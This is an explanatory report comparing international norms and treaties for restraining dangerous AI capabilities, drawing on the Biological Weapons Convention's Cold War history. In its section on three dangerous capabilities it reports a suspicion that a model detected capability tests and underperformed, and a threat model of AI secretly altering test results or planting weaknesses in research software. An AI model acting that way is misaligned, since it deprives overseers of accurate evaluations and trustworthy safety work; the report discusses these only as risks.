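# International norms or treaties for dangerous AI capabilities: the precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention

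## What separates an international norm from a treaty, and which AI capabilities are in question?

Governments can try to restrain a dangerous technology in two main ways, by negotiating a treaty or by building an international norm. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. An international norm is a shared expectation among states about how they ought to behave, whether or not any law states it. Governments, companies and researchers now argue over which of the two suits artificial intelligence (AI), and people on both sides cite the Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention), a treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

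Norms and treaties can be seen as points on a range of instruments that commit states to different degrees. In a treaty, states usually write down an expectation that some of them already held, and they can gradually stop following the treaty until little of that expectation remains.

### From an unwritten expectation to inspections

The least formal international norms are unwritten. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counts this record among the clear successes of nuclear governance. No treaty that the nuclear powers accept forbids such use outright. Scholars still dispute how much of this restraint comes from a norm and how much from fear of retaliation. The same doubt applies to any unwritten expectation, because restraint looks much the same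 from outside whatever its cause.

A state can also make a public commitment without waiting for others. South Africa dismantled its own nuclear arsenal and announced this in 1993. In a joint statement, several governments adopt the same wording without legal obligation, as with the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States has promoted since 2023. A resolution of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly can express the position of most of the world's states, but outside the UN's internal business it is only a recommendation, and its wording tends to be mild. For example, according to the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law*, in December 2018 the Assembly "took note" of a set of legal conclusions and encouraged states to support existing international law publications and libraries.

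Treaties differ greatly in verification, which is how parties check that others comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, whereas the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* lists more than twenty treaty actions, but knowing a handful is enough to follow most disputes. Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as fixing the form and content of the treaty, which the negotiating parties may do by a vote, by initialling or by signing. States then sign. For most arms treaties, signing signals intent and obliges the state not to undermine the treaty, but does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms.

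Ratification binds a state to a treaty and requires domestic approval. Depending on the constitution, a parliament, a head of state or both must approve; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same legal effect. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a state accedes to a human rights treaty by completing its national approval process, having the responsible official sign an instrument of accession, and sending the instrument to the UN Secretary-General in New York. "Acceptance" and "approval" also have the same legal effect as ratification. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains that some states use these terms when their constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify.

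Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because most treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. Reaching that number can take longer than the negotiations. Delegates negotiated the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, in six weeks in 1925, but it took effect only in February 1928, according to *The Norm against Biological Weapons*, a chapter of an online course from nonproliferation-elearning.eu. The Convention entered into force about seven years after talks began in 1968. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 had still not entered into force when Vermeer wrote in 2024, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and some of them had never ratified it.

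### Law without a text

States can also acquire legal duties through customary international law, which the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* defines as "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law". Envoys had immunity from arrest under customary law for centuries before states wrote the rule into a convention in 1961.

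The International Law Commission is a body of jurists elected by the UN General Assembly. Under its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), anyone who claims that a customary rule exists must show two things, each with its own evidence: that states follow a general practice, and that they do so not just out of habit but because they regard it as a legal right or duty. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*.

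A customary rule on AI could in principle form quickly, since the Commission sets no minimum period so long as the practice is widespread, representative and consistent. Practice includes official statements as well as physical acts and, in some circumstances, deliberately not acting. It is mainly the practice of states that counts, so a promise by an AI company contributes nothing directly. A General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it may serve as evidence of one. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. Because a handful of states lead AI development, a single objector might be the state that matters most, and its exemption could make the rule ineffective.

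A treaty may codify an existing custom, settle the form of one that is still emerging, or start a practice that later binds states that never joined the treaty.

### How a norm takes hold

Legal categories do not explain why states come to share an expectation. The best-known account, Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), follows a norm through three stages. A norm first emerges when advocates, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then campaigned for armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. His campaign produced the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. In the second stage, called a cascade, other states follow, often without any pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, a sense of belonging, or the good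 opinion of others. In the last stage, compliance becomes routine and hardly anyone debates the norm.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, and some 48 more adopted it in the following twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. It had 60 supporting states by May 1997, and states signed the resulting treaty that December, though Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified it then. The treaty entered into force only in March 1999, so the cascade of signatures came more than a year before the treaty took legal effect.

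Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses about the tipping point tentative and concede that they have no theory of why norms tip when they do. Many norms never reach that point. The temperance movement failed, for example, even though it shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink also distinguish between whether a norm exists and whether states obey it. When the United States explained why it had to keep its mines in Korea, it broke with the new norm against landmines but also confirmed that the norm existed, since otherwise it would not have needed to explain itself.

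Some states are also "critical", meaning that their absence would defeat the norm's purpose. Yet the political scientist Margarita Petrova points out that the bans on land mines and, in 2008, on cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed both, and she argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off. These precedents are hard to apply to AI. Dozens of countries held land mines, so a ban without the largest powers still removed a great many of them. But a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, so a cascade that left out those two countries would leave most of the danger in place.

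### Three dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm if someone misused it or the system escaped control. The three that dominate the debate are help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI, the American developer of the GPT models, tracks all three in its Preparedness Framework. The framework rates models by level of danger, with High below Critical, and ties safeguards to each level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, describes the testing and safeguards of two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

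OpenAI rates both models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, while a Critical model could, among other things, help an expert create a dangerous new one. It is unclear how close Astra is to Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own High-level tests showed a slight decline from the previous model. One outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found gains in some areas and losses in others. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected the tests and underperformed. This is a guess, though OpenAI does report more signs of such awareness in this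 model than in its predecessor. OpenAI has also begun to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology.

The evidence is clearer for cyberattack. OpenAI first applied its Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra in September, and both GPT-6.2 models also have it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. An outside test supports this assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model of 2026 to defeat. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours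 and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes the test's limits. The testers used a version of the model without the public version's safeguards. The network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching for intruders, so the test did not show whether the model could have stayed hidden. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thought the network was probably better protected than many real ones.

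AI that automates AI research is a less direct danger. It would make every other capability arrive sooner and place AI systems inside the work meant to keep their successors safe. OpenAI's threat model includes a system that alters test results or plants weaknesses in research software while appearing to do ordinary work. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in this category, which it calls AI self-improvement, and says it had not released a model at that level before. Sol falls short of that level. The April 2025 framework compares High to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The tests behind the rating include diagnosing failed experiments and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. Zvi sees a huge jump in the training test, but thinks the tests give a good enough picture only when combined with experience of using the model inside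 the company.

Each of these ratings is a company's judgement of its own product against thresholds it set itself. No treaty defines any of the three capabilities, and one that did would need tests that rival governments could agree on.

### Rules on use and rules on building

A rule can forbid states from using a capability or from building it, and both kinds of rule have been applied to biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them, which some did "just in case", according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu. The Biological Weapons Convention closed that gap by banning development, production and stockpiling.

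Applied to AI, a rule on use would forbid a government from using an AI agent to attack another country's hospitals or power grid. A rule on building would stop developers from training a system above some level of capability. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits of the second kind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The limits would apply across the industry to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes him as expecting further "transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity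 falls from about 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.7. He conceded that developers calculate perplexity on different data and that it does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks. Neither his post nor the press coverage names another developer that has agreed.

How much a rule on use can achieve depends on the capability. For cyberattack, it covers much of what people fear from governments, because the harm comes when someone launches the attack. For automated AI research, it covers very little, because a developer uses the capability lawfully on its own computers and the danger lies in what the research produces. A developer can also build a capability and restrict who can use it, though an arms-control lawyer would still call that possession. OpenAI, for example, planned to give the GPT-6.2 Astra setting with fewer cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

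The Biological Weapons Convention is relevant to this debate as the best-known case in which states went from banning the use of a class of weapon to banning its possession. It also deals with dual use, the problem that the same knowledge and equipment can serve peaceful and harmful ends. The Convention permits research on vaccines and treatments but gives little guidance on when such work becomes military. An AI model that finds security flaws raises the same difficulty, because both defenders and attackers can use it. Supporters of an AI treaty stress that Cold War rivals agreed on the Convention. Sceptics answer that it has no means of verifying compliance and that the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale.

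## Why might governments prefer informal norms to treaties?

Political scientists made most of the case for informal agreements decades before anyone proposed one for AI. Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) called them the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. An informal agreement ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

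Lipson calls an agreement more informal the further it falls short of ratification, a state's fullest endorsement. A promise by a junior official is more informal than one by a president, and a tacit understanding is more informal than a signed text. Lawyers ask instead whether an agreement is binding. It can bind two states under international law and still be informal in Lipson's sense, because no parliament ratified it. People who complain that treaties are slow often overlook such agreements.

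### What a government gains by staying informal

According to Lipson, governments may choose informal agreements to avoid a formal, visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the terms open to change, or to reach agreement quickly.

Ratification is especially hard in the United States because it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 2015 a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, and he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, quote this exchange and explain that American officials claim the power to make nonbinding agreements on practically any topic without asking Congress. Review inside the government is also light. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told them that the State Department approves a draft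 by email, or perhaps asks the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

Informal texts are also easier to revise. Lipson calls them "willows, not oaks". Treaty negotiators have to anticipate situations and write terms for each, because reopening a treaty later is slow and seldom practical. The drafters of a joint statement can leave questions open and meet again next year. This flexibility suits AI, because nobody can confidently predict which capabilities will worry governments in five years. Hathaway's slides *Nonbinding International Agreements*, hosted by the Council of Europe, list fast-moving technology among the areas where nonbinding agreements may work better.

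Some agencies choose informal agreements because they doubt they can keep their commitments. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her office prefers nonbinding agreements in case it loses its funding. A government might hesitate to make a binding promise to restrain AI for a similar reason, because keeping it would depend on private companies.

Informal norms also intrude less on a state's sovereignty. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, legally binding obligations combined with a third party that has authority over them. States can loosen any of these elements separately, and Abbott and Snidal argue that softer arrangements are easier to reach and intrude less on sovereignty. For AI, states would probably find the third party hardest to accept. An inspector inside a data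 centre might see code, chips and customer data that governments and companies guard closely, whereas a joint statement involves no inspections. A treaty can also leave out inspections, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, while still binding its members.

The last advantage is privacy. According to Lipson, informal agreements attract less attention at home, keep rival agencies out and set weaker precedents. Governments keep some of them secret. Secrecy makes it harder to build a norm, however, since other states cannot follow an example they have never seen. A secret understanding between Washington and Beijing might make both safer, but it would do little to create a shared expectation among other states.

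### The growth of informal agreements

Governments have been making fewer treaties. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, counted about 35 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the decade after 2000. They found none for 2011 to 2013, which must be an undercount, because states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty and the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 and deposited them with the Secretary-General. But national records show a similar fall. France's multilateral treaties, counting protocols and amendments but not European treaties, went from 206 in the 1990s to 90 in the 2000s.

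Over the same period, governments worked more through bodies not established by treaty, such as the G20 and the Financial Stability Board. But the decline in treaties does not prove that informal agreements replaced them. Pauwelyn and colleagues attribute part of the decline to saturation, because states had already covered many subjects by treaty. States also continue to make large treaties, including one on the high seas in 2023 and one on cybercrime in 2024.

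Bradley and colleagues have the most detailed evidence for a single country. They collected more than 3,000 nonbinding American agreements, partly through freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies and lawsuits against three of them. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, and President Obama about five. Binding executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, also fell, from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. By 2016, when the comparison ends, the nonbinding agreements they had collected were starting to outnumber the binding ones.

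The database is incomplete, and some of the growth may reflect which agencies publish their agreements. The Defense Department alone concludes "many hundreds and hundreds" a year, according to a government lawyer, and had released only a small share of them. But nearly all the officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed said that their agencies were relying more on nonbinding agreements, and most of the foreign experts they surveyed reported the same in their own countries, with a Dutch official the exception.

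### Are informal acts faster?

The table compares five treaties or attempted treaties with three informal acts that people often cite as models for AI.

| Instrument | Starting point | Agreement or announcement | Legal force | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention | First British paper, August 1968 | Opened for signature April 1972 | March 1975 | 44 months to signature, 79 to entry into force |
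| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, March 1980 | Opened for signature January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 months to signature, 205 to entry into force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Negotiations opened January 1994 | Opened for signature September 1996 | Not in force | 32 months to signature |
| Autonomous weapons talks | First meeting of experts, May 2014 | No treaty text; extended in November 2026 to 2028 | None | 150 months so far |
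| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | Adopted May 2025, annex unfinished | Not in force | 41 months to adoption |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives | Failed coup in Moscow, August 1991 | 27 September and 5 October 1991 | None | About 7 weeks |
| Obama-Xi cyber pledge | Chinese envoy's visit to Washington, September 2015 | 25 September 2015 | None | About 2 weeks |
| US moratorium on destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Russian test, November 2021 | April 2022 | None | 5 months |

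The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are the slowest case that directly concerns AI. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Before the November conference, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules, but countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Activists blamed Russia and the United States.

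The treaty form probably doesn't explain this delay. Under a consensus rule, military powers that want to avoid restrictions can block a nonbinding text as easily as a binding one. The same forum did adopt nonbinding guiding principles in November 2019, but even those came five and a half years after the first meeting.

A treaty can also be delayed after its main text is adopted, as the Pandemic Agreement has been. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the main text in May 2025 but postponed an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Nine rounds of talks had failed to settle it by November 2026, the Austrian outlet News.at reported,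 and the new target is May 2027.

Governments have also made informal commitments through unilateral announcements rather than negotiated treaties. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from most of its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar Soviet measures eight days later. In April 2022 the United States said it would no longer test missiles by destroying satellites, five months after a Russian test had scattered debris in orbit.

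The cyber pledge came about under the threat of American sanctions on Chinese companies. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Each side described the deal in its own statement. Bradley and colleagues class it as a nonbinding agreement and note that the underlying text was still undisclosed.

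The contrast in the table comes partly from the starting dates. Treaty talks usually begin on a recorded day, but work on a pledge tends to become public only in its last few weeks. American officials had complained about Chinese commercial hacking for years before the September 2015 pledge. Informal efforts that fail are also easily forgotten. The European Union began promoting a voluntary code of conduct for outer space in 2008, but the effort collapsed in 2015.

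The number of participants also affects how quickly states can agree. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a nonbinding agreement on security and human rights among 35 states, took almost three years to negotiate, about as long as the test-ban treaty took to reach signature. Some pledges may also be quick because they require little. By late 1991, for example, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and nuclear artillery in Germany had lost most of its purpose, so pledging to give it up may have required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007) make a similar argument about treaties. They argue that states often keep their treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

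One or two leaders could decide each of the three fast acts alone. An AI declaration that needed the consent of a hundred governments would probably lose much of its speed advantage over a treaty, even if it were not binding.

### Seventy-nine months

People worry about the pace of treaties on AI because the technology could advance a long way before a treaty takes effect. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, roughly the pace of recent estimates, it would double almost 20 times in the 79 months that the Convention took from the first British paper to entry into force. Eleven of those doublings would come before signature and almost nine while the signed treaty waited for ratifications.

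Nineteen and three-quarter doublings multiply the starting figure by about 880,000. A system that began with one-hour tasks would end with tasks that take a person about 440 years of full-time work.

Nobody can test a system on such a task, and the figure is too absurd to treat as a forecast. It also depends heavily on the assumed pace. If task length doubled every seven months, which is close to METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the same period would contain about 11 doublings and the multiple would be roughly 2,500. Task length is also a poor measure of danger, and an AI treaty need not follow the timetable of 1968.

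At either pace, a treaty written around current systems would take effect among far more capable ones. A pledge that took five months would also fall behind, by about one doubling at the faster pace, and would keep falling behind after its announcement. However, governments could update it with another announcement.

### Restraining conduct when the technology will spread

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues for norms based more on the nature of AI than on speed. It first notes that AI and nuclear weapons both need scarce physical inputs (advanced chips for AI, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons), so governments have some control over who can build the most capable systems.

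In other respects, AI differs from nuclear technology. A power reactor can run without the two processes that make bomb material, so inspectors can distinguish a civil programme from a military one. They can't draw the same distinction for an AI model, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it and cheaply remove its safeguards. AI developers are also mostly private. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

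Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour, since "state behaviors can nonetheless be constrained" when the technology itself cannot. In 2015, for example, the American and Chinese presidents promised not to use cyberattacks for commercial theft, although neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means to carry them out. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar joint statement to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also suggest that states could warn each other of dangerous AI incidents or of the start of large training runs.

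Two of their main precedents are binding, however. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets states develop powerful space technology but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and it makes them responsible for what their companies do in space. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulates how American and Soviet warships and aircraft behave near each other without limiting how many either side may build. So the argument supports rules on conduct over rules on technology, but it doesn't settle whether those rules should be norms or treaties.

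Informal norms also work better when violations are easy to see. When one warship cuts across another's bow, the second captain sees it and can protest the same day. But Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a military used AI in an operation, because a weapon may look the same with or without it. She still thinks political declarations and codes of conduct are more promising than a treaty on military AI, whose prospects she considers slim.

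### Promises that are cheap to break

Informal agreements are flexible, which makes them attractive but also easy to abandon. Lipson's example is the international monetary system after the Second World War. The United States formally promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price, but it could keep that promise only because European central banks had tacitly agreed not to redeem most of their dollars. The system collapsed when Germany and France stopped cooperating. In 2018, President Trump alone decided to take the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, and he did not have to withdraw from a treaty to do so.

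Leaders who care about keeping the other side to its word seem to recognise the difference between binding and nonbinding promises. Bradley and colleagues recount that President George W. Bush first offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding deal on nuclear reductions, and that Putin insisted on a binding one partly to secure the American commitment. American antitrust officials tend to use nonbinding memoranda with China, India and Russia, where the relationship is less developed. One official called these documents "trust-building exercises". Informal promises are thus most common between partners with the least reason to trust each other, which is the position of the United States and China over AI.

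Guzman, a legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states weaken their own promises when international law offers so few ways to enforce any promise. In his explanation, a company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, whereas a state that breaks a treaty may lose reputation or suffer retaliation, which does little for the injured state. A stronger agreement makes a breach less likely but more harmful to both sides, so a cautious government may rationally choose a weaker one. For a dangerous AI capability, a stronger agreement would seem the better choice, because a single breach could do great harm.

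Treaties can fail in the same way. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, so the treaty's legal force provided little beyond advance warning. Informal limits sometimes last longer than their legal status would suggest. SALT II, the strategic arms treaty signed in 1979, never entered into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely observed its limits for years. President Reagan described American restraint as voluntary while accusing the Soviet Union of violating the unratified treaty, and Lipson takes this as a sign that a tacit agreement existed.

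Whether the cyber pledge worked is disputed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing commercial secrets while working with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said this went against the 2015 commitment. The officials could cite the pledge as a standard, but it provided no inspector or court to settle the facts.

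Loose wording can also do harm. In 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles meant to clarify relations between the superpowers. According to Lipson, it wrongly implied that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions.

Governments can also use a nonbinding text to head off a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that scholars usually treat binding and nonbinding instruments as alternatives or complements and overlook how often they work against each other. A plausible example is the talks on autonomous weapons, where the United States proposed a nonbinding code of conduct in 2021 while many states were calling for a ban. Supporters could describe the code as a first step, but opponents could argue that it was a way to avoid going further.

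### Binding deals that were quick

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the usual example of a legally binding agreement reached quickly. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The two delegations first met in Moscow in October 1971, and the heads of the navies signed the agreement there seven months later, in May 1972. It took effect on signature because President Nixon treated it as an executive agreement and did not send it to the Senate. In Lipson's terms it was informal, although it had full legal force.

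Seven months understates how long the naval agreement took, however. The United States had proposed the talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union did not accept until late 1970. The Convention's 79 months are counted from the first proposal. Counted the same way, the naval agreement took about 50 months to reach signature, and the Convention took 44. The naval agreement took effect at signature, while the Convention waited another 35 months for ratifications.

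Some larger treaties have also moved quickly. The Outer Space Treaty went from its first drafts in June 1966 to entry into force in October 1967, helped by a nonbinding 1963 UN declaration that had already settled many of its principles. The landmine treaty took 29 months from Canada's invitation in October 1996 to entry into force, but its supporters managed this only by leaving a forum that decided by consensus.

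Some proposals for AI also favor agreements that are easier to reach. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency came more than ten years after the first UN discussions, and expects that states would have less time to agree on AI. He thinks a small group of leading states could agree sooner, but that their agreement would be somewhat less legitimate because the harm from AI would extend beyond their borders. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends narrow agreements on specific problems, starting with armed conflict, because a smaller subject leaves less to bargain over.

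A fast binding deal on AI would also be limited to what leaders can promise on their own authority. Nixon could commit the American navy because he commanded it. According to Bradley and colleagues, most commentators believe that a president acting alone can make binding agreements only on matters within his independent constitutional powers. Those powers might cover how the armed forces use AI against another country's networks. It would be much harder to extend them to the AI that private companies train in their own data centres, and a president would probably need authority from Congress first.

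## How did the Cold War produce the Biological Weapons Convention?

Two disputes that had little to do with biological weapons themselves took up about 60 of the 79 months between the first British paper and the Convention's entry into force. For almost 32 months, governments argued over whether to ban biological weapons without also banning chemical weapons. Once the Soviet Union had accepted a separate treaty, American and Soviet negotiators needed only about four months to agree on the text. Later, the treaty spent 28 months before the US Senate, mainly because of a dispute over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

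### A ban on use, with exceptions

Governments wrote the Geneva Protocol of 1925 in reaction to the First World War. Poison gas caused over a million casualties and more than 100,000 deaths in that war, according to the U.S. Department of State's negotiating history, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. Germ weapons had played almost no part, but the delegates in Geneva added "bacteriological methods of warfare" to the protocol's ban at Poland's suggestion.

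Many states weakened the Protocol as they joined it. France, the Soviet Union and Britain attached reservations, which are limits on what a state accepts in a treaty. Their reservations applied the ban only towards other parties and lifted it towards any enemy that broke it first. In practice this turned a ban on use into a promise not to use such weapons first. It also gave governments a respectable reason to stockpile them, since a state can't retaliate with weapons it doesn't have. The United States signed in 1925, but the Senate didn't agree to ratification until almost fifty years later.

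The Japanese army used gas and spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, though the State Department's history wrongly claims that neither side used such weapons. Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it. The United States had not ratified it either, but President Roosevelt warned the Axis powers against using gas by appealing to "the general opinion of civilized mankind".

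After the Second World War, diplomats usually discussed biological and chemical weapons as part of much larger disarmament plans. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed such a plan in 1962, but neither plan led to an agreement.

### Britain's proposal for a separate treaty

In August 1968 Britain proposed a treaty that would ban the production and possession of biological weapons and leave chemical weapons for later. It made the proposal in a working paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a forum in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Few governments seemed to depend on biological weapons, but armies had used gas in modern wars and many still stored it to deter others, so they would want reliable inspections before they gave it up.

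The British accepted that inspectors could not reliably find a secret biological programme, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. They still thought a ban was worth having, because a state that cheated would not gain much if the weapons had little military value.

Later that month, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The Senate cancelled its vote on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in response, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to a volume of State Department papers on arms control. The British still presented a full draft on 10 July 1969 and a revised one on 26 August. Parties would promise not to use biological weapons in any circumstances, which would have closed the loophole for retaliation. They would also give up production, possession and any research aimed at production.

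The Soviet Union and its allies answered on 19 September with a draft that covered both chemical and biological weapons. Their representative argued that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two together and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The objection had some merit, since a government that gave up only its biological weapons could claim credit for disarmament while keeping its chemical ones. American officials replied that a ban on biological weapons was easier to reach and should not wait for a reliable ban on chemical ones.

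### Nixon's renunciation

While the diplomats argued, the US government was reviewing its own weapons. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969, according to the summaries of declassified papers in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. His department was late with its contribution, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, extended the deadline to October.

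The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, reported that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological weapons. The review's main report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), urged officials to keep the two kinds clearly apart in law, military planning and public discussion. Laird also wanted to drop the abbreviation CBW because it lumped together two separate programmes. Without this separation, Nixon could hardly have given up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

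The National Security Council met on 18 November 1969 and focused on chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides, which suggests that the participants found biological weapons the easier question. On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would unconditionally give up all methods of biological warfare and would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The Defense Department was to plan how to dispose of its biological stocks.

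The process took seven months from Laird's request and needed no vote in Congress. The army began destroying its biological weapons in 1971, before any treaty existed.

Nixon's secret order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was more detailed than the announcement. It limited the biological programme to defensive purposes such as immunisation, but let scientists study the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where they needed to know what to defend against. For example, a scientist testing a vaccine against an airborne weapon may have to make an aerosol of the germ. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this work from weapons development, and the same difficulty carried over to the treaty.

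The order also directed the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological programmes. Publicly, Nixon (1969) supported the "principles and objectives" of the British draft but said his government would seek to clarify parts of it, "to assure that necessary safeguards are included".

The announcement did not mention toxins, poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins act like chemicals, but manufacturers usually make them by biological processes. The *New York Times* reported that officials disagreed over whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons, and members of Congress complained about the omission. The White House extended the ban to toxins on 14 February 1970.

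### Nixon's reasons

*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) examines how the administration reached these decisions and some of their unintended consequences. The declassified papers and later accounts suggest several motives, but nobody can rank them with much confidence.

Nixon's official reason for renouncing biological weapons was that they were not very useful. Germs take days to make people ill, so they do little to stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, and an infectious disease may spread to the side that used it. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and his officials had found no compelling military advantage in the programme.

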